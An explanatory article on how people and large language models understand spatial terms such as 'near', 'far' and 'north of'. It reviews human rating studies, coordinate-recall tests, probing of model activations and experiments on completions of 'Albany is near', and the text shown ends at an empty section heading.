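# How large language models interpret "near", "far" and other spatial terms

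## What "near" and "far" mean to people

Spatial terms are words and phrases that relate things in space, such as "near", "far from", "north of", "within" and "this". People use them to give directions, advertise flats and record where they found a plant. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now read and write them too. A map shows whether Leeds is north of London but not whether it is near London, because "near" has no fixed distance. A cup near a laptop is a hand's width away, while a town near Paris may be fifty kilometres away. Listeners can usually work out the rough distance from the scene. Researchers have tested whether language models do the same, and how much geography the models have learned from text. The natural comparison is with human speakers, whom linguists, psychologists and geographers have studied for much longer.

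### Why "near" is vague

In "a café near the station", the station is the reference object, the thing from which the speaker judges nearness. Beyond some distance, called the threshold, a café is no longer near the station. "Near" is vague because nobody can say exactly where the threshold lies.

The computer scientists Minock and Mollevik (2013) wanted a database to handle requests for "a nearby Indian restaurant". In *Context-dependent ‘near’ and ‘far’ in spatial databases via supervaluation*, they describe a vague relation as one that has borderline cases and resists inquiry, meaning that further facts don't decide those cases. For example, measuring the distance to a borderline restaurant more accurately usually doesn't settle whether it is nearby. By contrast, if someone asks which buses travel down D Street, it may be unclear whether buses that never stop there count, but one more question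 settles that.

"Near" is subject to the sorites paradox, which the Greeks posed about heaps of stones. If a café is near the station, moving it by a distance too small to notice should leave it near. But if every such move left it near, enough of them would put the café on another continent and it would still count as near the station. Some move must therefore make it no longer near, though no particular one seems to. Nearness also isn't transitive, since each village on a road may be near the next without the first being near the last.

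Minock and Mollevik handle borderline cases with supervaluation, a technique from philosophical logic that considers every way of making a word precise. For example, if distances are whole numbers from 0 to 20, speakers agree that 2 is near and 10 is not, and "near" means "less than *n*", then *n* can be anything from 3 to 10. A distance of 1 is near on all eight of these thresholds, so it counts as near. A distance of 11 is near on none, so it does not. A distance of 5 is near on five of them but not the other three, so the system gives no verdict. In the full version, each context has two thresholds, one below which things are near and a higher one above which they are far. This is tidy, but it replaces one blurred edge with two sharp ones, and Minock and Mollevik admit that they struggle with the café that moves imperceptibly.

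People's ratings of "near" decline gradually with distance, without a sharp cutoff. *Spatial Prepositions in Context* (Costello and Kelleher, 2006) reprints results from an earlier experiment by Logan and Sadler, who showed people an O at the centre of a seven-by-seven grid and an X somewhere else on it. People rated "the X is near the O" from 1 (bad) to 9 (good). Ratings reached 8.5 beside the O and fell to about 2 in the corners, still above the minimum.

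### What moves the threshold

Scale, the size of the scene under discussion, has the largest influence on what people call "near" or "far". *The influence of geometrical and non-geometrical features*, by van der Zee, Adams and Niemi, gives the examples of Mercury, which is near the Sun at some 30 million miles, and a plant, which is near a window at two centimetres. Moving the threshold between "near" and "far" as the scale changes is called scale adaptation, and people do it without noticing.

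The use of "near" also depends on the objects' relative size. A hut can be near a city, but it sounds odd to say that the city is near the hut. Distance can't be the reason, because it is the same in both directions. A reference object helps the listener know where to look, and a city does this better than a hut. Van der Zee and colleagues note the same contrast at a smaller scale, where "the nail is near the hammer" is fine but "the hammer is near the nail" is less so. According to Haris, Cohn and Stell (2025), in *A semantic and context-dependent approach to the interpretation of ‘near’*, the relation is symmetric between fixed objects of similar size, but when one is much bigger, it becomes the reference object.

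What counts as near also depends on what the speaker wants to do and on the kind of object. In an example from Minock and Mollevik, the White House isn't near the Capitol in Washington for someone with five minutes to walk, but it is for someone with an afternoon to spend. They also ask whether rain matters, and whether "near" covers a longer distance for a hospital than for a restaurant. Costello and Kelleher point out that "near" means something quite different for a bomb than for a harmless object of the same size.

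In a small scene, these influences matter little compared with distance. Van der Zee and colleagues asked 85 English-speaking and 89 Finnish-speaking students to rate sentences about pairs of photographed objects, shown either 9 or 78 centimetres apart on a projection screen. Some pairs belonged together, such as a pencil and a sharpener, and others didn't, such as a pencil and a matchbox. On a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), "near" averaged 1.7 at the short distance and 6.2 at the long one. Whether the objects belonged together shifted ratings by only a few tenths of a point, and in opposite directions in the two languages, a difference the researchers attribute to Finnish grammar. Because the experiment used only two distances, one clearly near and the other clearly far, it can't show where "near" stops applying, and it left little room for subtler influences to show.

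Costello and Kelleher looked at a subtler influence, the presence of a third object. Twelve people saw 48 images of coloured shapes and rated sentences such as "the circle is near the triangle" from 0 to 9. The triangle, say, sat in the middle of a grid and the circle in one of six places. A third shape was either absent or in one of seven positions, all equally far from the triangle. Its presence lowered the ratings even when it stood on the opposite side of the triangle from the circle, and the ratings dropped further when it stood close to the circle. The authors sum this up in a formula:

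nearness of circle to triangle ≈ −(distance from circle to triangle) + (distance from circle to third shape)

Across the images with a third shape, the first term alone correlated with the average ratings at about 0.93, and both terms together at about 0.99. Each correlation is based on six averages from a dozen people, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact values.

The effect may also depend on whether people see the objects in stages or all at once. *On the role of informativeness in spatial language comprehension*, a dissertation that includes two rating experiments on "near" and "far", concludes that people use context to scale their judgments. In the first experiment, the objects appeared in stages, and the third object shifted the ratings. In the second, all three appeared at once, and the shift disappeared. This fits poorly with Costello and Kelleher's results,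 because their shapes also appeared together in a single image.

### "Near" beside "north of" and "within"

*Cultural and Language Influences on the Interpretation of Spatial Prepositions*, by Hall and Jones, looks at towns on a map, which are very different from shapes on a screen. The study is useful partly because it tested "near" and the compass words in the same way. The participants were 24 people in Britain, 35 in Austria, who worked in German, and 49 in the United States. Each looked at a printed map of part of South Wales and read a caption saying that a photo was taken in a place, left blank, "near" a given town. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how well each of sixteen villages would fill the blank.

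People in all three countries agreed about the extremes. Aberthin got a median rating of 9 in each country, and Llantwit Major got 2, 1 and 1. People from the same country disagreed about places in between. Llandow had medians of 5.5, 5 and 3, and the middle half of the British answers spread over three points of the scale. Ratings depended on distance, while direction and road links had no significant effect. Hall and Jones tried three simple geometric rules (concentric bands, straight-line distance and distance by road), but none fitted well, because individuals varied so much.

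Hall and Jones conclude that neither language nor culture makes a significant difference. This slightly overstates the agreement on "near", since British and American ratings differed significantly for six of the sixteen villages. They attribute this to the Americans not knowing the area, which is plausible, but the way the Americans were surveyed may also have contributed, since they were a colleague's friends and co-workers and filled in the forms in their own time. Either way, there is no single human threshold for judging a language model's answer right or wrong. People's answers are spread out, and a wide range is normal in the middle of that spread.

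Other spatial terms have definite truth conditions, so whether they apply can be checked by measurement. One place is north of another if its latitude is higher. A restaurant is within 100 metres of a metro stop if the distance is 100 metres or less. "Nearer" and "nearest" are also definite, since it can be clear which of two restaurants is nearer even when it is unclear whether either is near.

In ordinary speech, people use even these terms loosely. Hall and Jones's participants treated "north" as a matter of degree, depending on the angle. Pen-Y-Lan and Aberthin are both north of the town by latitude, but Pen-Y-Lan got a 9 for "north", while Aberthin, which lies between north and east, got a 6 for "north" and an 8 for "east". Aflaki, Stock and colleagues (2022), in *What Do You Mean You're in Trafalgar Square?*, found that people also use "in", "at" and "on" for things that are only close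 by. So a question about "north of" has a definite answer only if the person asking means the strict sense, and a fair test has to make that clear.

### "Near" in Lake District writing

Rating tasks ask people to judge sentences that someone else wrote. Haris and colleagues went to the sentences writers produced unprompted, in a collection of 80 texts about the English Lake District from 1622 to 1900, over 1.5 million words of guidebooks, travel accounts and the like. They picked ten pairs of places that a writer had called near each other and measured the distances on present-day maps, in a straight line and on foot. Six of the ten give the range:

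| What the writer located | Reference object | Straight line (km) | On foot (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullswater, a lake | Pooley Bridge, a village | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Bowness, a settlement | Windermere, the lake | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Greta Hall, a house | Keswick, a town | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Castlerigg, a viewpoint | Keswick | 1.65 | 2.30 |
| Newlands, a valley | Keswick | 5.18 | 6.90 |
| Long Meg and Her Daughters, a stone circle | Penrith, a town | 10.41 | 12.2 |

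The longest distance is eighty times the shortest, within one small region. Haris and colleagues give a reason for each pair, such as the type of object, its size or the means of travel. They interpret the long distances as a sign that earlier writers had a different sense of nearness.

The table supports less than that. All three Keswick examples are compatible with one generous threshold of, say, six kilometres. Showing that the threshold moved would require examples of places that writers declined to call near, and the study has none. It also has no modern writers for comparison. The reasons come from rules devised for the study, and nobody asked readers whether those reasons were right. Even the distances depend on which part of Keswick is used, since Castlerigg is 1.65 kilometres from the centre but less than six metres from the edge of the town on the modern map. The study does establish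 that "near" in real prose covers a very wide range of distances, and that a reader needs to know something about stone circles and market towns to guess which part of the range applies.

### How a language model learns these words

A language model that learns from text alone has only the prose to work from. The model is a program with up to hundreds of billions of adjustable values, or more. During training, it reads a passage and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the values slightly to raise the probability of the piece that did come next. Repeating this over a vast amount of text produces a program that can continue almost any passage plausibly, one piece at a time. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

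A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, such as whether Bath is near Bristol. A few-shot prompt first gives a few worked examples, such as five pairs of cities, each labelled "near" or "far". The examples influence the answer without changing the model's stored values. This matters more than usual for "near" because the examples can reveal a distance threshold. A few-shot test may then measure how well the model copies the example writer's idea of nearness.

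Some text gives distances or locations directly, such as the mileages in guidebooks and the coordinates in encyclopaedias. Text also reflects distance indirectly through co-occurrence, which is how often two names appear in the same sentence. Neighbouring towns are often mentioned together because they share bus routes, weather forecasts and football leagues, and a program that predicts words well will pick up this pattern. But co-occurrence also depends on fame and trade, so London and New York are often mentioned together despite being far apart. A model could therefore learn which names appear together without learning anything like a map.

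Haris and colleagues had a similar problem with the word "near", which isn't always spatial. In one of their texts, an unhappy lady lives with a worthless man "near twenty years". They used DistilBERT, a small 2019 model from a family trained to fill in missing words, to represent "near" in each sentence as a list of numbers. A clustering program then sorted the sentences into four groups by the similarity of those numbers. One group consisted mostly of "nearly". An expert labelled 130 sentences from the other three groups by whether "near" meant near a named place, near something unnamed, or something non-spatial.

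The groups matched the expert on 84 of the 130 sentences. In the non-spatial group, 19 of the 35 sentences were in fact spatial. A sentence that began "Near the library was the room in which he died" ended up next to one that began "Near the church is a public house", which suggests that the numbers reflected sentence structure as much as meaning. DistilBERT is much smaller than the models behind current chatbots, and the authors did not train it further, so this is weak evidence about what language models can do. But tests of such models need care, because a model can seem to understand "near" when it has only matched a pattern of words.

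Experiments on larger models therefore need to test separately whether a model knows where places are and whether it adjusts its use of spatial terms to the scene, as people do when they switch from describing a table to describing a county. A model could have the distance from Long Meg to Penrith exactly right and still misjudge whether a walker would call it near.

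## Recalling the coordinates of cities

The most direct way to test whether a model has learned a city's location from text is to ask for the city's coordinates. Latitude gives a place's position north or south of the equator, and longitude gives its position east or west of Greenwich, both in degrees. One degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres. Unlike questions about what is "near", a question about coordinates has a right answer, and researchers can score a wrong answer by its distance from the true location.

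Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, ran an early test on 3,527 cities of at least 100,000 people. They put each city's name into sentences such as "She moved to X" and recorded the numbers a model used to represent the name. They then trained a second, much smaller program to estimate the city's coordinates from those numbers. They trained it on 80% of the cities and tested it on the other 20%.

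Word2Vec had the lowest average error, 2,612 kilometres, which is slightly more than the distance from London to Istanbul. This 2013 method gives each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever the sentence. The newer models did worse, with average errors of 3,077 kilometres for the larger version of BERT (2018) and 4,498 for GPT-2 (2019). Word2Vec's advantage may come from its training text, which Liétard and colleagues put at 150 billion words of news, against 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia for BERT. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, so that a name gave no clue to its location, and the errors rose to between 6,900 and 8,100 kilometres. The real errors were much lower, so the models had learned some geography, roughly enough to get the continent right.

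### Asking for coordinates in 2023

In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023) asked models directly for the coordinates of the same 3,527 cities. This was the first of three experiments. In the other two, they had a model complete "Albany is near" and worked out cities' locations from distances. They tested two families of models from Meta, OPT and LLaMA, each in two sizes of about 7 and 13 billion adjustable values. They also tested Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion LLaMA trained further to follow instructions. All were small even for 2023, but unlike ChatGPT they were open to inspection.

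OPT and LLaMA only continue a text, so the question was an unfinished sentence. One wording was "The geo-coordinates of Kathmandu are", and the other had "latitude and longitude" in place of "geo-coordinates". The zero-shot prompt contained only the unfinished sentence. The three-shot prompt began with three finished sentences about other cities, such as "The geo-coordinates of Peoria are 40.69 and -89.58."

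Models that continue text don't always give coordinates. For Lobito, one continuation was "Lobito is located in Angola", which is true but can't be scored. Bhandari and colleagues therefore reported, for each test, the share of cities for which the model gave coordinates and the average error over those cities.

| Model | Wording | Zero-shot error (km) | Cities answered | Three-shot error (km) | Cities answered |
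|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 6.7 billion | geo-coordinates | 3,085 | 21% | 7,714 | 98% |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | latitude and longitude | 3,009 | 43% | 7,304 | 99% |
| OPT, 13 billion | geo-coordinates | 2,452 | 18% | 6,830 | 98% |
| OPT, 13 billion | latitude and longitude | 2,780 | 22% | 6,052 | 98% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | geo-coordinates | 1,082 | 84% | 1,634 | 99% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | latitude and longitude | 521 | 10% | 1,469 | 99% |
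| LLaMA, 13 billion | geo-coordinates | 864 | 89% | 1,069 | 99% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | latitude and longitude | 386 | 31% | 1,634 | 99% |

Alpaca received an instruction instead of an unfinished sentence. Its error was 1,799 kilometres on 76% of cities with the first wording and 2,158 kilometres on 99% with the second.

### Why the error depends on the answer rate

The main result was that LLaMA-13B's error was 85% lower than Word2Vec's, at 386 kilometres compared with 2,612. But the 386 figure covers only 31% of the cities. If a model gives coordinates mainly for cities whose coordinates were common in its training text, its average error will be low even if it has learned little about the rest.

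The OPT results show how large this selection effect can be. With no examples, the smaller OPT answered for only 21% of cities, and its error on those was 3,085 kilometres, about as good as BERT's. With three examples, it answered for nearly every city, and the error rose to 7,714 kilometres. Liétard and colleagues got a similar error, 7,825 kilometres, from Word2Vec with shuffled coordinates, so OPT did little better than guessing over the full list.

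One can make a rough correction by assuming that LLaMA-13B would have done no better than the shuffled control on the cities it skipped:

- "latitude and longitude": 0.31 × 386 + 0.69 × 7,825 ≈ 5,500 km
- "geo-coordinates": 0.89 × 864 + 0.11 × 7,825 ≈ 1,600 km

On this assumption, the wording that produced the headline result does twice as badly as Word2Vec, while the other wording still beats it comfortably. The assumption is harsh, because LLaMA-13B did much better than guessing when three examples led it to answer for 99% of cities. Its error was then 1,069 or 1,634 kilometres, depending on the wording, which is 59% or 37% below Word2Vec's, and these figures need no correction. LLaMA was an advance on Word2Vec, but an improvement of up to about 60% is much easier to defend than one of 85%.

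Bhandari and colleagues found that adding examples to the prompt raised both the answer rate and the error. They suggest that the training data may lack the coordinates of some cities, and that examples almost force a model to answer for those cities anyway. This is plausible, and it would mean that the zero-shot figures cover the easier cities. But the examples may also have made the model give wrong answers for some cities that it would otherwise have got right. The published averages can't settle this because they cover different sets of cities. Comparing the errors for the same cities under both prompts would.

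The comparison with Word2Vec is uneven in other ways too. The small program that read Word2Vec's numbers had learned from the coordinates of about 2,800 cities, while LLaMA was given three at most, which makes LLaMA's result more impressive. The prompts also gave only a city's name, which can be ambiguous. San Jose in California and San José in Costa Rica are almost 5,000 kilometres apart, and a few such mix-ups can raise the average error a lot even if most answers are close.

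LLaMA may also have seen many of the answers in its training text. *Coordinates from Context* (Masis and O'Connor, 2025) cites a finding by Ilyankou and colleagues that 19% of the documents in Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that developers often use for training, contain geospatial data. A prominent source was links to Google Maps, which often contain both a place's name and its coordinates. A model that has seen enough of these links could learn which digits follow "Kathmandu" as it would learn a telephone number, without learning that cities with similar coordinates are close together.

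### Reading a location from inside a model

The opposite is also possible: a model might have something like a map inside it that its answers don't show. Researchers look for one with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. The activations are the numbers that the model computes as it processes a text. Liétard and colleagues' small programs were probes. The simplest kind, a linear probe, works like this:

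1. Collect the names of places whose coordinates are known.
2. Run each name through the model. The model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces several thousand activations for each piece of text. Save the activations for the last piece of the name at one layer.
3. Set some of the places aside for testing.
4. For the remaining places, find a weight for each activation such that multiplying the activations by their weights and adding up the results gives roughly the right latitude. Find a second set of weights for longitude.
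5. Apply the same weights to the places set aside and compare the estimates with the true coordinates.

As a formula, with activations *a* and weights *w*:

estimated latitude = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

A linear probe is trained without changing the model. It can only multiply and add, so it can't compute much about geography itself. If it accurately predicts the locations of places that weren't in its training data, the model's activations must already contain those locations in a fairly simple form.

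Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, applied this method to Llama-2, Meta's successor to LLaMA. Their world list had 39,585 places, including cities, lakes and buildings, each with a Wikipedia article viewed at least 5,000 times over three years. Two other lists covered the United States and New York City. They chose the probe's weights to minimise the squared errors, with a penalty on large weights to make the probe less likely to memorise individual places.

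They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for a probe that does no better than giving the average location every time. These are the results for places the probe hadn't seen:

| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

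A small neural network, which is a more flexible probe than a linear one, raised the 70-billion-parameter model's world score only from 0.911 to 0.926, so the location was encoded in a nearly linear form. The fit improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Putting the question "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made little difference, so the activations contain the location even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

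An R² of 0.911 means that the typical error is the square root of 1 − 0.911, or about 30% of the spread (the standard deviation) of the places' coordinates. On a world map, that is accurate enough to recover the continents but far too coarse to tell which of two neighbouring towns is closer. In New York City the typical error is about 80% of the spread, which is only slightly better than placing everything in the middle, so the recovered coordinates are little help in judging whether a café is near the station.

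A probe could also produce a decent world map from activations that record only which country each place is in. It could learn where each country belongs and put every French town in the middle of France. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without places from one country, then tested it on places there. They scored each place by the share of all places whose estimated positions were closer to its true position than its own estimate was, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the average score worsened from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out of training.

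That is a clear drop but still far better than chance. The probe tended to place the omitted country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, because the activations might instead encode membership in larger groupings that cross borders. For New York City, leaving out a borough gave 0.433, which is close to chance.

De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, looked for geographical patterns inside a model without training a probe on coordinates. They ran 20,343 place names from the United Kingdom, Italy and four north-eastern US states through Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model. For each of the 12,288 neurons (internal units) in three of the model's layers, they calculated Moran's I, a statistic that is high when neighbouring places have similar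 values. They found clear geographical clustering in 1,841 of these neurons (15%).

Some of this clustering could come from the prompts. Each one included the place's state, province or UK country, so a neuron that responds to the words "Northern Ireland" will show a cluster even if it doesn't encode location. One neuron gave better evidence of encoding location, because its values rose steadily from the north of Italy to the south although the prompts named only towns and provinces. But the same neuron also had high values for New York State and Northern Ireland, which have little to do with southern Italy.

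To separate such mixtures, De Sabbata and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of "features", most of them zero at any one time, in the hope that each feature represents a single thing. One feature responded strongly to southern Italy and hardly anywhere else. Only 67 of the 32,768 features had a clear geographical pattern, which the researchers interpret as a sign that geographical information is sparse and diffuse. But 99.5% of the features were zero for every place name in the study, and the 67 make up more than two-fifths of the 150 or so that ever responded. The researchers call these results preliminary and say that their decomposition needs improving, so neither proportion is strong evidence of how the model represents geography.

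### Does the model use the location?

A probe shows that a location can be read from the activations, but the model may not use that information, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's output changes.

They picked individual neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 whose connections resembled the probe's weights, set them to zero one at a time, and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's next-word predictions worsened most. For one neuron, the next word was "Europe" in five of the ten worst cases, including a sentence about Mount Etna being one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. For another, all ten passages were about climate. This suggests that the model uses these neurons when the text is about geography. But ten worst cases per neuron is a small and selective sample, and the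 test didn't compare these neurons with randomly chosen ones.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried a more direct test on GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021 with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave it sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of" and altered the activations for the city's name partway through the model. One alteration made a probe's estimate of the city's location more accurate, and another made it less accurate. The first raised the share of countries the model named correctly by only 0.0018, or about two cities in a thousand, while the second reduced that share almost to zero.

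Chen and colleagues suggest the imbalance arose because GPT-Neo was already doing about as well as it could. That may be true, but a large enough change to a model's activations can ruin its output whatever those activations represent. A related experiment is more convincing. They trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's final layer and then altered an earlier layer. Random noise did not affect the classifier's accuracy, but moving a city towards its true location raised it and moving the city away lowered it. When they shifted Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the classifier's answer.

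So the location has some influence on later computation, at least in a small model answering questions about countries. None of these studies tested whether the location affects how a model uses "near".

### Coordinate recall in newer models

Newer models can locate a well-known landmark to within a few hundred metres. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash by asking each model 100 times for the coordinates of one landmark in Innsbruck, Austria. The typical errors were 268 and 317 metres. One model's answers varied by less than 20 metres but centred on a point about 316 metres too far north, so consistent answers are not necessarily accurate.

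The errors are much larger for less famous places. Masis and O'Connor gave each model the names and countries of 1,000 locations from English Wikipedia, along with two worked examples. Including the country avoids most of the San Jose problem. The average error was 215 kilometres for Llama 3.3 (70 billion adjustable values), 217 for Llama 3.1 (405 billion) and 326 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion), so the largest model did no better than one about a sixth of its size. All three errors are far smaller than LLaMA-13B's 1,069 kilometres, although the places and prompts were different.

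Masis and O'Connor also gave the models a description of an unnamed place together with the coordinates of the places it mentioned. The average errors in locating the described place fell to between 36 and 92 kilometres. Recalling coordinates was harder for these models than reasoning from coordinates they had been given.

Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, tested 14 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One task reversed the usual question by giving coordinates and asking for the city, drawn from a database of places with more than 15,000 people. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right country 97% of the time, the right province 73% and the right city 23%. The weakest, Qwen3-8B, managed 59%, 26% and 1%. (Two of the paper's tables disagree about GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini: one gives them 2.5% and 12.9% for cities, and the other has these the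 wrong way round.)

Another task was more like the 2023 experiment. The models received a city's name and either its latitude or its longitude, and had to supply the other to within 0.1 degrees, which is about 11 kilometres at most. The average success rate was 8.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro again had the highest, at 12.4%.

These scores are low for such recent models, but the test was hard. One question asked about a San Diego at 10.3 degrees north, which can't be the Californian city, at about 33 degrees. The city-naming task gave no credit for naming a nearby town. Given coordinates in Villanueva, Colombia, GPT-4.1 named the right province but answered Maicao, a town 50 kilometres away. Models often substituted a larger town nearby. Truong and colleagues also turned off or reduced the models' step-by-step reasoning. Scores varied widely by region, averaging 14.7% for cities in North America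 and 2.6% for those in South Asia.

Truong and colleagues argue that the models have general geographical knowledge and haven't memorised coordinates, because moving the coordinates by around a kilometre barely affected the answers. This doesn't follow, because a kilometre is only about a hundredth of a degree, and a model that had memorised each city's coordinates to one decimal place would usually pass the same test. The poor results on missing coordinates are better evidence that the models haven't memorised the database.

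### What coordinates reveal about a place

Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether models could use coordinates to work out what a place is like in *Seeing Is Locating*. They studied six decision models, which are language models adapted to give a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The models rated 2,000 locations around the world from 0.0 to 9.9 on properties such as temperature and population density. The researchers compared each model's ranking with the ranking from real measurements, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

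The models saw either the coordinates alone or the place's name. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, behaved differently from the other five when it had only coordinates:

| Property | Coordinates, five models | Coordinates, GPT-6 Luna | Place name, all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.82–0.88 | 0.85 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Rain and snow | 0.70–0.75 | 0.70 | 0.87–0.94 |
| Population density | 0.34–0.40 | 0.70 | 0.74–0.80 |
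| Built-up area | 0.24–0.36 | 0.67 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Lights at night | 0.23–0.32 | 0.70 | 0.79–0.87 |

Wongso and colleagues point out that temperature changes smoothly across a region, while population density can change completely between a city and the countryside around it. A model can rank temperatures fairly well from latitude alone, because places far from the equator are generally colder. To rank population density, it needs to know what is at each point, and the models in *GPSBench* mostly lacked that kind of knowledge.

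Their image tests fit this explanation. Adding coordinates to photographs of plants and animals raised the four openly available models' accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, because the region narrows down which species are likely. The gain was negligible for everyday photographs.

Giving the five models place names closed most of the gap. Names appear in far more sentences than coordinates do, and those sentences often mention whether the place is a city or a village. GPT-6 Luna did nearly as well on population density from coordinates alone as the others did from names. So not all language models have this weakness, though the study doesn't explain why Luna differed.

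## Completing "Albany is near"

In their second experiment, Bhandari and colleagues tested how a model uses "near" by having it complete "Albany is near" and measuring how far the places it named were from Albany. They did the same with "close to" and "far from". As a control they used "Albany and", because "and" doesn't indicate distance. If the model treats "near" as a spatial term, the places it names after "near" should be closer to Albany than those it names after "and".

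The researchers picked 93 cities in the contiguous United States, balancing size against coverage of most states. LLaMA-13B completed ten prompts for each city, fifty times each, giving 500 completions per city and 46,500 per phrase. To vary the completions, the researchers drew each piece of text at random from the model's 100 most probable options, favouring the more probable ones. Cities that came up often were therefore those to which the model gave a high probability.

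Prompts with "near" and "close to" produced closer cities than prompts with "and", and prompts with "far from" produced more distant ones. Bhandari and colleagues also drew heatmaps for Albany, Fort Worth, Fresno and the small town of Havre, Montana. In almost every case, the completions for "near" clustered around the city in the prompt, while those for "and" were scattered across the country.

Completions of "Albany is near" formed two clusters, one around Albany, New York, and the other around Albany, California, some 4,000 kilometres away. When the prompt was "Albany, New York is near", almost all completions were around Albany, New York. A town next to Albany, California is a sensible answer to the shorter prompt, but it counts as a huge distance, so the results for bare city names make the model look worse at "near" than it was. The words "New York" may have made other cities in the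 state more likely, but "near" must also have contributed something, because replacing it with "and" gave no clear cluster for Albany, New York.

### What the correlations measure

The heatmaps cover only four cities. To summarise all 93, Bhandari and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which can fall as low as −1 when one ordering is the reverse of the other. Here is an example with real distances from Albany, New York, but invented numbers of completions:

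| City | Distance (km) | Distance rank | Completions | Completion rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | 130 | 1 | 20 | 4 | 9 |
| Boston | 220 | 2 | 30 | 5 | 9 |
| Buffalo | 420 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Chicago | 1,140 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Dallas | 2,290 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

With *n* cities and no ties, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 36) / (5 × 24) = −0.8

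The result is strongly negative because the model in this example mostly named the closer cities.

The researchers also wanted to know whether LLaMA was only repeating its training text. They counted how often each city, and each pair of cities, appeared in the sentences of CC100, a text collection made from Common Crawl web pages. LLaMA's developers had trained it on Common Crawl too, so Bhandari and colleagues treat CC100 as a good approximation of what the model had read. They then correlated these counts, and the distances, with the number of times the model completed one city's name with another's:

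| Correlation of the number of completions with | near | close to | far from | and |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two cities | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Co-occurrence of the two cities | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Frequency of the city the model named | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Frequency of the city in the prompt | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Even a very good model couldn't get a correlation close to −1, so −0.33 is not as weak as it looks. Someone who completes "Albany is near" sensibly will name the same few places repeatedly and never mention Dallas or Seattle. If a model named only the five nearest of the other 92 cities, and named nearer ones more often, the remaining 87 would tie at zero mentions and the correlation would be only −0.39. Naming the ten nearest would give −0.54. The calculation also ignores places that aren't among the 93 cities. If Troy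 isn't on the list, "Albany is near Troy" doesn't count, although Troy is just across the river.

The 0.03 correlation for "far from" is harder to interpret. Bhandari and colleagues attribute it to vagueness, since no threshold defines "far", but no threshold defines "near" either. A simpler explanation is that most of the United States is far from Albany, so a speaker can correctly name any of dozens of cities and has no reason to prefer Seattle to Dallas. But a model that ignored "far from" and named cities at random would also score about zero, so this correlation can't show whether LLaMA understood the phrase.

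### The argument for awareness

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that language models "possess genuine geospatial awareness" because distance affects the completions of "near" much more than those of "and", while co-occurrence and the fame of the named city affect "and" more. They accept that co-occurrence has some effect on "near", but attribute it to what the geographer Waldo Tobler called the first law of geography, that near things are more related than distant ones. A model that names nearby cities will therefore also tend to name cities that co-occur with the one in the prompt.

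The published correlations allow a rough test of this. Distance and co-occurrence correlate at −0.20. (The paper's text calls this correlation positive, but the negative value in its table is what Tobler's law predicts.) If co-occurrence were the only reason why "near" led to closer cities, the correlation between distance and completions should be about

−0.20 × 0.24 ≈ −0.05

The actual figure is −0.33, so the model wasn't just naming whichever cities most often share a sentence with Albany. This supports the authors.

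The same calculation in the other direction doesn't. If co-occurrence mattered only because nearby cities co-occur, its correlation with the completions of "near" should be about

−0.20 × −0.33 ≈ 0.07

It is 0.24, so Tobler's law accounts for less than a third of it. Co-occurrence had its own influence on "near", only slightly smaller than the 0.26 for "and".

This is less surprising because co-occurrence also depends on how prominent the cities are. *Using toponym co-occurrences to measure relationships between places* found that co-occurrences of Dutch place names in Common Crawl fit a gravity model very well. In such a model, the tie between two places grows with their size and shrinks with the distance between them.

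The frequency of the prompt city adds nothing to the argument. Every city got 500 completions, however famous it was, so a correlation close to zero was almost guaranteed.

### What a sentence count misses

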